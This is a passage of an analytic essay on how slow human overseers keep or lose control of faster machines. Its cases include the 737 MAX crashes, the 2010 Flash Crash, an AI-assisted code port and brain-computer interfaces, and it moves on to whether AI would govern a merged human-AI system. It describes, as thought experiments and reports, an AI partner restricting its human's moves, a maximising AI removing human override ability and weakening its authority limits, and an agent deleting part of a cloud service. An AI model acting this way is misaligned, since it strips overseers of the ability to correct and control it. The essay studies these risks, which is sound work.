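A decoder also needs information about what the user meant to do before it can learn from a mistake. A common solution is to display a target during training and assume that the user is always trying to move straight towards it. This works as long as the user cooperates. If the user is looking at something else, the decoder learns the wrong meaning for the user's signals.

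In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and colleagues combined an adaptive decoder of this kind with the AI copilots described at the start. Three people without paralysis and one paralysed person wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp. In one task, they moved a cursor to targets on a screen while a copilot helped by inferring where they were heading. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the rate achieved without it.

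In the other task, the participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new places, and the copilot used a camera to find the blocks. The paralysed participant couldn't do this alone but finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, so most of the fine correction must have come from the machine. The person's contribution was smaller but essential, because the camera couldn't show which block the person had in mind. With four blocks on the table, that first choice carries only 2 bits.

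The experimenters specified the targets and the moves, so they could tell when the copilot guessed wrong. To find out how easily a user can overrule a wrong guess, they would have to ask the user to change targets in mid-reach, as with the cup and the glass.

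## When have slow overseers kept or lost control of faster machines?

The participants in these experiments risked nothing if a machine guessed wrong. Pilots, traders and software engineers also oversee machines that act faster than they do, often with much more at stake, and some of their successes and failures are documented in detail.

### The trim on Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX dived into the sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft carried software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). An aircraft can stall if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, so when a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could turn the stabiliser back with a thumb switch, but pulling on the control column moved only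 the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge.

The aircraft had two of these sensors. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the two readings differed by about 21° from the take-off run until the end of the recording. At one point the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°. A summary, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), explains that only the faulty sensor fed MCAS, and that nobody had told the pilots MCAS existed. MCAS could lower the false reading to an acceptable value only by putting the aircraft into a dive.

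For more than five minutes the captain undid each nose-down movement with the thumb switch, then handed the controls to the first officer. The flight history in the report gives the length of each movement, so we can add up what each side did:

| Pilot flying | MCAS trimmed nose down | Pilot trimmed nose up | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | About 96 seconds, in 21 activations | About 122 seconds | Between 4.5 and 6.3 units |
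| First officer | About 24 seconds, in 5 activations | About 10 seconds | Fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units |

MCAS turned the stabiliser by about 0.25 units per second and the thumb switch by about 0.2, so a pilot had to hold the switch for roughly 1.25 seconds to undo each second of MCAS. In total, the captain held the switch for 1.27 times as long as MCAS ran, almost exactly what was needed, while the first officer held it for less than half as long as MCAS ran. As the stabiliser moved, the first officer pulled the column harder, eventually with 93 pounds of force, but the elevator couldn't overcome the larger stabiliser. The recording ended about a minute after the handover.

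While the captain was flying, he was the effective regulator. He treated MCAS as a disturbance and cancelled its effects, which kept the aircraft near the 5,000 feet he had asked for. After the handover, MCAS moved the aircraft towards a reference that Boeing's engineers had chosen on the assumption that the sensor was correct, and the result served nobody's aims.

MCAS activated about once every 15 seconds, which gave a pilot plenty of time to press a switch, so slow reflexes don't explain this. But it would keep activating for as long as the sensor was wrong, and someone had to counter it every time while also flying the aircraft. The column was shaking to warn of a stall, the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and heights, and controllers kept sending new headings. The first officer spent much of the captain's five minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.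 The flight history includes no conversation about the trim before he took over.

The same aircraft had a similar fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, moved the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit and landed safely in Jakarta. They were no stronger or faster than the next crew, but with the motor off they no longer had to counter MCAS's commands.

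### When switching off came too late

An overseer who can switch off a machine also needs enough power to reverse what it has already done. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022) reports that the final investigation found the left sensor failed immediately after take-off. The crew switched off the electric motor, but by then MCAS had already trimmed the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast. They could not turn the wheel by hand, probably because of the force of the air on the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

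The investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to the false sensor reading. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, disputed several findings and thought the report paid too little attention to human performance. Both positions are compatible with the figures from Lion Air, where one pilot kept up with MCAS and another did not. If a design needs a person to keep making the same correction perfectly for an unlimited time, someone will eventually fail to do it.

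Boeing later changed MCAS in three ways, none of which made the pilots react faster. It now acts only if both sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Five seconds in a futures market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

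A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's reference was a selling rate equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and sold them on to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A person with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would have seen almost 400 contracts change hands before responding to the first.

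At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's Stop Logic function halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It does this when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and move the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return and so with the market's recovery. The company owns the exchange, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. One crash can't show how far the price would have fallen without the pause. The regulators also reported that more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through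 at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny because dealers had left token offers in the system that they never expected anyone to accept. But these shares differed from the E-Mini in other ways besides the pause, so they are a poor control group.

The people and programs that started buying again did the compensating. Nobody had set a target for the price. The selling program had a target, its 9% share, and kept to it while the price collapsed, just as the worker with the thermometer under the cold tap kept the reading below 300 degrees. The exchange's staff had set a limit on how violently the market could move before it had to stop, which is looser than a price target. They kept control of that limit because they had chosen it in advance and had a program as fast as the trading enforce it. The price fell 1.7% in the last 15 seconds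 before the pause, and it would have dropped further if a person had needed to notice the fall and press a button.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer in charge.

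No engineer could have read that much code closely. Someone who read 400 lines an hour, ten hours a day, would have covered 44,000 lines in 11 days, or about 8% of the original. Tests did the detailed checking instead. A test runs a piece of the program and compares what it does with what it should do. Most of Bun's tests are written in the languages that Bun runs, so the same tests can check both the Zig and Rust versions.

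Here the machine did nearly all the compensating. Each failed test was an error signal, and Claude changed the code until the test passed. The engineer, Sumner, still set the target by deciding that the new program should behave like the old one. The old program and its tests specified that behavior in far more detail than a person could have supplied in 11 days. Sumner also decided whether to accept the result.

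This is close to the best case for a slow overseer. The original program is a complete working example of what its owner wants, and a wrong line does no damage until somebody releases the translation. Both advantages shrink when an agent writes something new or acts directly on the world. Tests also cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so the engineer's control over the rest depended on how well Claude had understood the original.

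### Beer's two remedies

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer spent much of his career applying Ashby's law to companies and governments. A manager always has less variety than the organisation under them. Beer proposed *amplifying* the manager's variety, *attenuating* (reducing) the variety that reaches the manager, or both, and called this variety engineering.

Suppose a supervisor can handle 20 unusual cases a day, but 100 arrive. Training four colleagues to apply the same rules would amplify the supervisor's capacity to 100. A rule that automatically settled the 80 most routine cases would attenuate the load to 20. Either would close the gap, though the supervisor could still personally handle only 20 cases a day.

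Bun's tests amplified what one engineer could check. The trading pause was attenuation, since there were no new prices to react to for five seconds. Boeing's requirement that both sensors agree attenuates false alarms before they can move the tail. On the Lion Air flight, almost nothing attenuated the variety of the fault before it reached the crew. One bad sensor produced a string of different warnings, and the pilots had to work out that they had the same cause.

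Attenuation can also remove information the manager needs. Beer therefore wanted organisations to have what he called an *algedonic* channel, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent signals straight to the top without anyone summarising them. Amplification can spread errors, because colleagues or programs that apply a supervisor's rules will also apply the mistakes in them, much faster than the supervisor could.

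### Does human oversight fail mathematically?

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses Beer's ideas to argue that an unaided person cannot oversee a company's AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. It reasons that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents and tools while the variety of a human mind stays fixed, so unaided oversight fails for mathematical reasons rather than because of poor management. CASE matches four disciplines to four levels: control theory for a single agent, complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for people working with agents, and engineering operations for the whole fleet.

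They express this in two inequalities. The first compares the entropy of the overseer's responses, *H*(*O*), with that of the behaviour needing regulation, *H*(*A*):

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between *A* and *O*, which can never be greater than *H*(*O*). The inequality therefore holds for every overseer, however bad, so it can't show that any overseer will fail. If the overseer is asleep, for example, *H*(*O*) is zero and *H*(*A*|*O*) equals *H*(*A*), and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.

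The second one can fail:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

Here *V* stands for variety and *G* is the gain from amplifiers such as automatic sorting and summaries. Whether a person falls short depends on what counts as the agents' variety. An agent that takes ten steps and chooses one of 20 tools at each has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 43 bits. If each sequence needed its own reply, a person who acts on 10 bits per second would need more than four seconds for every run and couldn't keep up with a thousand agents. But if the only possible replies are "carry on" and "stop", one bit is enough. Telukunta and colleagues define *H*(*A*) as the behaviour *requiring regulation*, but their argument about multiplying tools and agents concerns all behaviour, and they don't show that the part needing different replies grows equally fast. Treating all behaviour as variety the regulator must match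 is the popular reading of Ashby's law that Heylighen and Joslyn warned against.

The one bit still has to be correct. Someone or something must sort the 20¹⁰ sequences into harmless and harmful, which may take far more work than sending the answer. This is a better argument for automatic checks than the inequality.

The paper's three empirical studies don't measure *V* or *G* either. One used AI models to classify 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents. Weak supervision played some part in 69% of them but was the primary cause in only two. The second figure is small because the method assigned each failure to the earliest level that could have stopped it. Another study placed all 35 company deployments it examined in the lowest band of maturity, but it counted a safeguard as missing if the company hadn't described it in public. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and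 also that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice.

Their practical warning is more convincing. A company that makes it easy to launch agents can soon have more interactions than anyone is watching, because 10 agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other and 200 agents form 19,900. They have run such systems themselves, and report that once launching agents became automatic, growth became limited by how quickly they could build up oversight.

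### Does every action need its own human answer?

CASE recommends that software absorb routine variation, AI systems investigate anomalies, and people approve in advance only the kinds of action with serious consequences.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of oversight that work at different speeds, and illustrates them with a hospital that uses AI to read scans. In *real-time* oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In *systemic* oversight, a developer follows the results for many patients and retrains the system if its accuracy drifts. In *compliance* oversight, an officer checks that the hospital meets its legal duties and can order retraining. The developer changes how the system reads all later scans without responding to any single one, much as the slow outer controller of a distillation column changes the reference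 of the fast inner one.

This slower kind of oversight works when errors are frequent enough to detect and mild enough to survive. A reviewer who checks 300 random actions and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That may be enough for an agent that sorts email. But if one action in a million would be disastrous, a sample of 300 from that million has only a 0.03% chance of including it. Such an action needs to be checked before it happens, though the check can be automatic, like the exchange's price limit.

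Requiring a person to review each action can make matters worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. A reviewer with four seconds for each decision has this responsibility but too little time to fulfill it.

Evidence on how much people can review comes mostly from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

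So doubling the flow of changes did not visibly overwhelm the human or automatic checks. But the share of changes reversed is a coarse measure. If it stays the same while the total doubles, twice as many bad changes get through, and reversals include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The study also covers only a doubling, whereas in the Bun port, by the estimate above, the code arrived about 12 times as fast as one person could read it.

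### Variety at every scale

A general theory of when a coarse overseer is enough would have to distinguish large matters from small ones. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends Ashby's law to make this distinction. It takes its idea of scale from *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014), which defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of components that take part in it. For example, an army of ants has an enormous variety of small movements, but it can move a large object only if many ants pull the same way.

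Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a system as a set of components, each facing its own part of the environment. The system *matches* its environment if each component has a different response for each condition that requires one. To measure variety at different scales, they divide the system into more and more parts, one cut at a time. The complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole system. At scale *n* it is the mutual information between the two parts that the latest cut separated, so it counts information that shows up repeatedly across the system. They prove two results:

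- If a system matches its environment, its complexity is at least as great as the environment's at *every* scale.
- The complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the components' separate entropies. With fixed components, more coordination therefore means less variety in the details.

Their example has two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. If the rooms need heat independently, one switch for both thermostats can't match them. If the rooms always need heat together, two thermostats that vary independently can't match them either, despite having more total variety.

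The same calculation works for a person overseeing four AI agents, each repairing a different part of a program. Every hour there is one question with the same answer for all of them, such as whether to work on the old version or the new one. Each agent also faces a question of its own, such as which of two repairs to make. Let each question have two equally likely answers, independent of the others. In bits, the complexities are:

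| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the work requires | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The person sends all four agents one two-bit order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The agents settle both questions independently | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person answers the shared question, each agent its own | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 8 because each component has 2 bits. The person who gives everyone the same order has more than enough coordination but too little detail. The work requires 5 bits at scale 1, and the order supplies 2. The independent agents have plenty of detail, but nothing makes them choose the same version. Only the last arrangement has enough at every scale. The person there supplies one of the 5 bits and still decides the matter that affects the whole program.

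The person doesn't need to match the agents' variety here, but the combined system does, so something else has to cover the fine scale. As with Ashby's original law, enough variety doesn't guarantee the right choices. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their mathematics ignores cause and effect. The last row would be the same if an agent chose the version and the person repeated its choice, so the table can't show who set the target.

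The example also assumes that small matters stay small. Telukunta and colleagues describe an imagined case in which an error at scale 1 spreads to the whole fleet. One agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and writes this into a memory that other agents share. They act on it, lock accounts across the company and overwhelm the human staff with thousands of reports.

They measure this danger by the average number of further errors, *k*, that each error causes. If *k* is 0.5, one error leads to an average of two in total, and if *k* is 0.9, it leads to ten. If *k* is above 1, errors can keep multiplying until something intervenes, like the unstable processes in the data-rate theorem. A coarse overseer can leave the details alone only while *k* is safely below 1, or when a halt comes before the errors have spread far.

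### What happens in 35 seconds

The AI company OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had earlier paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Whether 35 seconds is quick depends on what is happening in the meantime. The table applies the same delay to several processes, some of them from the cases above:

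| Process | Change during 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| An error that doubles every hour | Grows by 0.7% |
| An error that doubles every minute | Grows by half |
| An error that doubles every second | Grows 34-billion-fold |
| The E-Mini, if it kept falling as it did just before the pause | Falls by another 4% |
| Lion Air's stabiliser, from the first MCAS activation after the handover | Moves from 5.4 to 1.3 units |
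| One language model writing 100 tokens per second | Writes about 14,000 characters |
| A thousand copies of that model | Write about 14 million characters |

A person would need around 12 minutes to read the 14,000 characters. In a training run that lasts weeks, stopping within 35 seconds will save nearly all of what the overseers wanted to save. A 35-second delay would have been too long for the futures market, where the whole pause lasted five seconds, and for the aircraft, which had less than a minute left.

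The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the order. Before that, a person or a monitor has to notice the problem, and someone may have to decide whether it is serious enough to stop an expensive job. If that takes ten minutes, the full delay is 635 seconds, and halving the 35 seconds would hardly matter. An automatic trigger like the exchange's would remove most of the wait but would also cause some false alarms. In a training run, a false alarm wastes some computing time, so a sensitive trigger makes sense. Shutting off an aircraft's controls by mistake would be far more dangerous.

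A halt can't undo what has already left the system, as the Ethiopian crew found with their stabiliser. OpenAI has reduced this problem by running its frontier training without live internet access. Whatever a model writes in the last 35 seconds before a halt can then reach far fewer places, and the people in charge have more time to examine it.

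## Would a faster AI part become the regulator of a merged human-AI system?

The pilots, traders and engineers in these cases were separate from the machines they oversaw. Some technologists would like to end that separation by connecting brains directly to AI, so that a person and a program act as one system. An argument from cybernetics predicts that the person would not stay in charge of it:

1. Keeping a system's variables near their targets takes variety and speed.
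2. In a merged system, the AI part has far more of both than the human part.
3. The AI part therefore does the regulating, whatever roles anyone has assigned.
4. The AI part's goals therefore govern the system.

The first two steps are mostly true, although regulating a slow process takes little variety or speed, and an AI with a high output rate may still respond slowly. If the AI part responds sooner than the person, can sense the variable, and has enough authority over it, it will probably do most of the compensating, at least for disturbances too quick for a person.

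The argument's last step, from regulating to governing, doesn't follow. A thermostat does nearly all the compensating for temperature changes in a house, but the householder still sets the target. The argument also needs the premise that the AI part has its own reference, or that it can change the human's reference or what the human perceives. Speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this condition.

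Ashby's law limits only the side that has to respond to disturbances. If the AI's actions serve the person's target, they count as responses, and having more of them can only help. They count as disturbances that the person would have to match only if they push the outcome away from that target. So anyone who cites the law to show that people can't control a more capable AI has already assumed the missing premise, that the two have different targets.

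### The case for merging

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Neuralink co-founder Elon Musk argued for merging people with AI. His long-term aim for the company is a closer symbiosis between the two through a higher-bandwidth connection. He estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI could communicate at terabits per second. With that gap, he argued, even a friendly AI would find dealing with a person "like talking to a tree".

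Musk thought that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. Neuralink's reported rates are still far below that, and even a megabit per second would leave a person much slower than a computer. A program that sends a terabit per second is a hundred billion times as fast as a person who sends 10 bits per second, and a million times as fast as a person who sends a megabit. Musk also expects people with more bandwidth to become more verbose, much as an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes, so some of the extra bits would add nothing.

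In the same interview, Musk makes another argument that doesn't depend on bandwidth. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, his name for the older parts of the brain that produce desires for food and sex, but largely serves it. In his account, phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two. A benign AI might join this layer and work to satisfy the limbic system, with humans as the AI's "source of will". Fridman objects that people also want to relieve suffering. Musk agrees that some do, and says that understanding the universe is a higher-level goal of his own.

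The two arguments support different conclusions. More bandwidth would help the human part do some of the regulating. A source of will only has to set the target, which can take very few bits, as with the gunner who swings a heavy barrel with two fingers. If Musk is right about the limbic system, a simple part can already direct a much cleverer one. The human in a merged system would then need an AI that served it as the cortex serves the limbic system more than it would need a megabit of bandwidth.

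Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017) gives a fuller account of Musk's plan. Musk feared that a small group would monopolise AI or that the AI would go rogue, and he wanted to spread its power among the public, as a democracy does. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav quotes Urban's description of what merging would feel like. When the AI solved a problem, the person would think "I got it". Disagreeing with the AI would feel like the internal debate people have when they want to work but also want to put it off.

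But a feeling of ownership is poor evidence of who sets the target. In the experiments with adaptive machines, most participants thought they had done fairly well, including those the machine had led to its own ideal. Someone who can't tell the AI's goals from their own has also lost the easiest way to notice a conflict between them.

### How much of the system would still be human?

In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with Hawking that people should connect their brains to computers, and proposed doing it with tiny robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he expected this to keep people level with AI for only a couple of decades, to around the middle of the century, because electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's and the number of connections in a brain doesn't grow exponentially. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec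 with observing that a hybrid brain would eventually be about 99.999% non-biological, which would make the biological part "pretty trivial".

That point could come quickly. If the electronic part began equal to the brain and doubled every year, it would make up more than 99.999% of the whole after 17 years. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) recommends adding to the brain over replacing parts of it, because additions are less bound by the brain's own limits and so more likely to keep up with AI. Such additions would also outgrow the brain soonest. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis concluded that merging was pointless, since the result would hardly differ from an AI with no human in it.

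This is a good argument about which part would do the thinking, and so regulate, but a much weaker one about which part would set the target. A thermostat's dial sets the target for a heating system, yet it is a trivial part of the system by weight, cost or energy. The parts of the brain that supply its basic drives are likewise a small fraction of its volume. Kurzweil also didn't think a trivial biological part meant trivial human influence. He believed people could shape the outcome to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are".

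Whether an artificial addition to the brain changes a person's values depends largely on how it works and how gradually it is integrated, not on how fast it runs. An extension that worked like the rest of the brain and grew into it gradually might leave those values roughly as they were. Software that worked very differently could change how the original brain operated, and the engineer Kevin Warwick has suggested that people with such implants might come to hold distinct "cyborg values".

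Competition threatens the human part more than its size does. niplav points out that the AI limits a human-AI pair while the AI is the weaker of the two, and the human limits it once the AI is stronger. Pairs that wait for a person to understand and decide might then lose to systems with no person in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined something similar among minds that run on computers, where those that accept modules that alter their values outcompete those that refuse. If human-AI pairs do lose in this way, the surviving systems could end up following targets that no human chose, even if no AI fought for those targets. This pressure would vary with the task. A one-second delay is expensive in futures trading, but a person who takes a week to choose a house loses very little.

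### Is merging more than a faster connection?

niplav looked for a clear explanation of what merging would involve and couldn't find one. Most proposals seemed to amount to faster interaction. With an implant, a person could rate an AI's plans or inspect its workings, but people can already do both with a keyboard. If implants made people twice as good at supervising an AI, an AI that became twice as capable would cancel the gain. niplav accepts that a large enough increase in speed can change what is possible, but doubts that a constant factor will be enough.

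Three of the designs niplav considers would divide the work differently. In the first, the AI shows the person possible outcomes, the person signals how desirable each one is, and the AI works towards the ones the person prefers. The AI regulates and the person sets the target, provided that the AI describes the outcomes accurately. In the second, people do the long-term planning and the AI handles the short term, which resembles the slow and fast loops of a distillation column. In the third, the person can overwrite the AI's policy at any moment. An AI that was trying to maximise something would have a strong reason to remove this ability, because the person could use it to stop the maximising.

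niplav also rejects Urban's comparison with the limbic system. People live with inner conflict, but the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own, and an unaligned AI might be exactly that. Musk's version of the comparison partly escapes this objection, because there the cleverer part serves the simpler one. Its weakness is elsewhere. On the account of the brain by Byrnes described earlier, the cortex serves the older parts because it has been learning from their rewards since birth. An AI learns from whatever rewards its developers choose, and plugging it into a brain wouldn't change what it had already learned.

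Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the future of AI, has called the idea of creating an aligned AI through brain implants "quite dubious". He argues that the plan needs an aligned AI to connect to, which makes the implant superfluous, and that an aligned AI could provide the implant later if people still wanted one. This seems right as an objection to merging as a safety plan, but it doesn't count against connecting people to an AI that already does what they want. The paralysed participant with the robotic arm gained a great deal from a copilot, and nobody expected the connection to give the copilot its goals.

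### A chess partner that plays around its human

Even an AI that pursues a human's stated goal may have reasons to limit what the human can do. In a thought experiment from the AI safety literature, an AI plays chess as White against a team made up of a human and another AI. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. On Black's other turns, the AI partner can move any piece, including the queen. The human has told it to put winning above everything else.

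If the human plays much worse than the partner, the partner may do best to arrange its pieces so that the queen can hardly move. The human can still make any legal queen move after rolling a six, but few are available and none matters much. The die represents the difference in speed, since an AI acts many times for each human decision.

The following example uses invented numbers to show when this would help Black. Suppose Black makes 60 moves in a game, so the human gets about ten of them. Each of the human's moves lowers Black's chance of winning by some number of percentage points, compared with the move the partner would have made. Boxing in the queen prevents these drops but itself lowers Black's chance by 20 points, because Black then has to play without its best piece.

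| Cost of each human move | Cost of ten human moves | Gain from boxing in the queen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 points | −10 points |
| 3 points | 30 points | 10 points |
| 5 points | 50 points | 30 points |

The partner restricts how a weak player's queen can move, but not a good player's. As the partner improves, the same human moves look worse by comparison, so a human whose queen once moved freely could have it restricted without having played any worse.

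One reply to the thought experiment is that the human wanted to play, not just to win, and the dilemma arises because the instruction mentioned only winning. If a free queen is worth more than 10 points to the human in the middle row, a partner that shared the human's goals would leave it free and accept the lower chance of winning. If the human cares only about winning, they lose nothing they value when the queen is boxed in.

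The reply also suggests that the human could threaten to play badly on purpose unless the partner gave the queen more room. By the numbers above, this could easily backfire. If the human's moves lose 1 point each, the partner leaves the queen free, but a credible threat to lose 5 points per move would give the partner a reason to restrict it. The threat works only if restricting the queen loses more points than the human can lose by playing badly.

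The reply works for a partner that knows how much the human values taking part, but instructions seldom include that information. In the game as described, the AI does nearly all the regulating but pursues the target the human gave it, so in one sense the human still sets the reference. But suppose the human changes their mind halfway through and now prefers a long, interesting game to a quick win. If the queen was their only way of showing this, the partner will keep pursuing the old target.

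### How many answers would the AI need?

The same question arises on a larger scale when a team of people supervises a powerful AI that always reports truthfully and asks them to decide whenever it is unsure. Its questions might grow faster than the people could answer them, and they would lose control even though the AI was acting to keep them in control. They might keep up by enhancing their own minds, as Musk hopes. The AI might also grow without producing more questions that need a human answer. For example, an hourly choice between two versions of a program remains one bit whether it directs four agents or four thousand.

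The remaining possibility is that the AI needs only a finite message specifying what people want, after which nobody has to answer any more questions. The message could be short if the AI already thinks in concepts close to human ones. Picking one of a million goals it already understood would take about 20 bits, which a person could send in two seconds at the 10 bits per second that people manage in most tasks.

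If the AI didn't share those concepts, the message might have to be about as long as a description of a brain. Suppose that description takes one bit for each of a hundred trillion connections. A person sending 10 bits per second for eight hours a day, 200 days a year, would send about 58 million bits a year and finish in 1.7 million years. At Musk's megabit per second, sending the message day and night would take a little over three years.

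A high-bandwidth implant might make a real difference here by conveying a target too detailed to put into words. It wouldn't help the person keep up with the AI from moment to moment, which is the benefit Musk claims. niplav doubts that an implant could convey such a target, because the brain probably doesn't store what a person ultimately wants separately from their plans and habits. An implant that copied everything would also copy the habits people are trying to break.

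A finite message also fixes the target when someone sends it, but people change their minds. Either the message has to specify how the target should change, or the AI has to accept later corrections.

### Losing control to nobody

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes the ability to change a target. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. The paper calls whoever sets the goals an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a *system*. This is close to the distinction between reference-setter and regulator, except that an entity is in control only if it has both a goal and a system that works.

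Being in control, on this view, takes four things:

- The entity can set goals and also reset them.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- The system has enough variety to deal with disturbances.
- The goals of its parts are compatible enough with those of the whole.

Chin and colleagues divide variety into what a system *can* do and what it *will* do, and argue that Ashby's law concerns the second. A furnace that could heat a house in a blizzard won't do so if someone has configured it never to run at full power. The claim that an AI part has more variety than a human is usually about what the AI can do. If its designers let it act only after the person confirms a target, much of that variety goes unused. Such limits also reduce the range of disturbances the AI can deal with.

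The human part's variety can also shrink. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. If something similar happened in a merged system, the person would get worse at regulating because they didn't have to do it, and an early test of whether they could take over would soon be out of date.

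People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. Courts have to deal with fake evidence that is easy to generate and hard to check, and journals have to deal with many poor papers. In these cases AI adds to the disturbances, and an institution that can handle ten such submissions a day may fail at a thousand. Chin and colleagues also describe an AI agent that deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost control of whatever depended on the service, but the agent didn't gain control of it.

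A merged system could also drift, with a human who can no longer regulate it and an AI that regulates it badly. The numbered argument leaves out this possibility because it assumes that some part must govern. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes a truck skidding on a wet road, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses have existed for a long time. To find out whether an AI has taken over, one still has to ask whose target the system is following.

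### Four kinds of AI part

The answer depends much more on how the AI part works than on how fast it is:

| The AI part | Who regulates | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Has no reference of its own | Mostly the AI | The human, apart from details left open |
| Has a reference that differs from the human's | Mostly the AI, until it reaches the limit of its authority | Mostly the AI, until it reaches that limit |
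| Filters what the human perceives | The human, the AI or both | Whoever controls the filter |
| Learns which policies change the human's behaviour | Both | Whoever chose what the AI learns to achieve |

If the AI has no reference of its own, the argument shows only that the AI does the regulating, because it has no goals that could govern the merged system. The person's instructions will still leave a lot open. If a task could end in a million ways and the person's request narrows these to a thousand, the request supplies about 10 of the 20 bits needed to pick out one result. The AI's training, or chance, supplies the other 10. This hardly matters if the person would be equally happy with any of the thousand. If not, they can correct the result, as long as the AI accepts a new target as readily as it accepted the first.

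The numbered argument works best when the AI has a different reference from the person's. Such an AI treats the person's corrections like any other disturbance, and the better it regulates, the more completely it cancels them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who decides to steal the cargo. The driver still has full control of the truck, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries.

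As with the cart, the final result depends more on authority than on speed, and in a merged system authority depends on what the AI's output connects to. A person whose implant only makes suggestions still controls their muscles, bank account and the off switch, but they may control very little if the implant moves their muscles directly. Limits on what the AI's output connects to also have to last, because an AI of the kind niplav describes would have a reason to weaken them.

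**An AI that filters what the human perceives** can, like the false display in the greenhouse, set the target without doing any of the regulating, whatever its speed. Chin and colleagues see a milder version in recommender systems, which affect what people believe about the world by choosing what they read.

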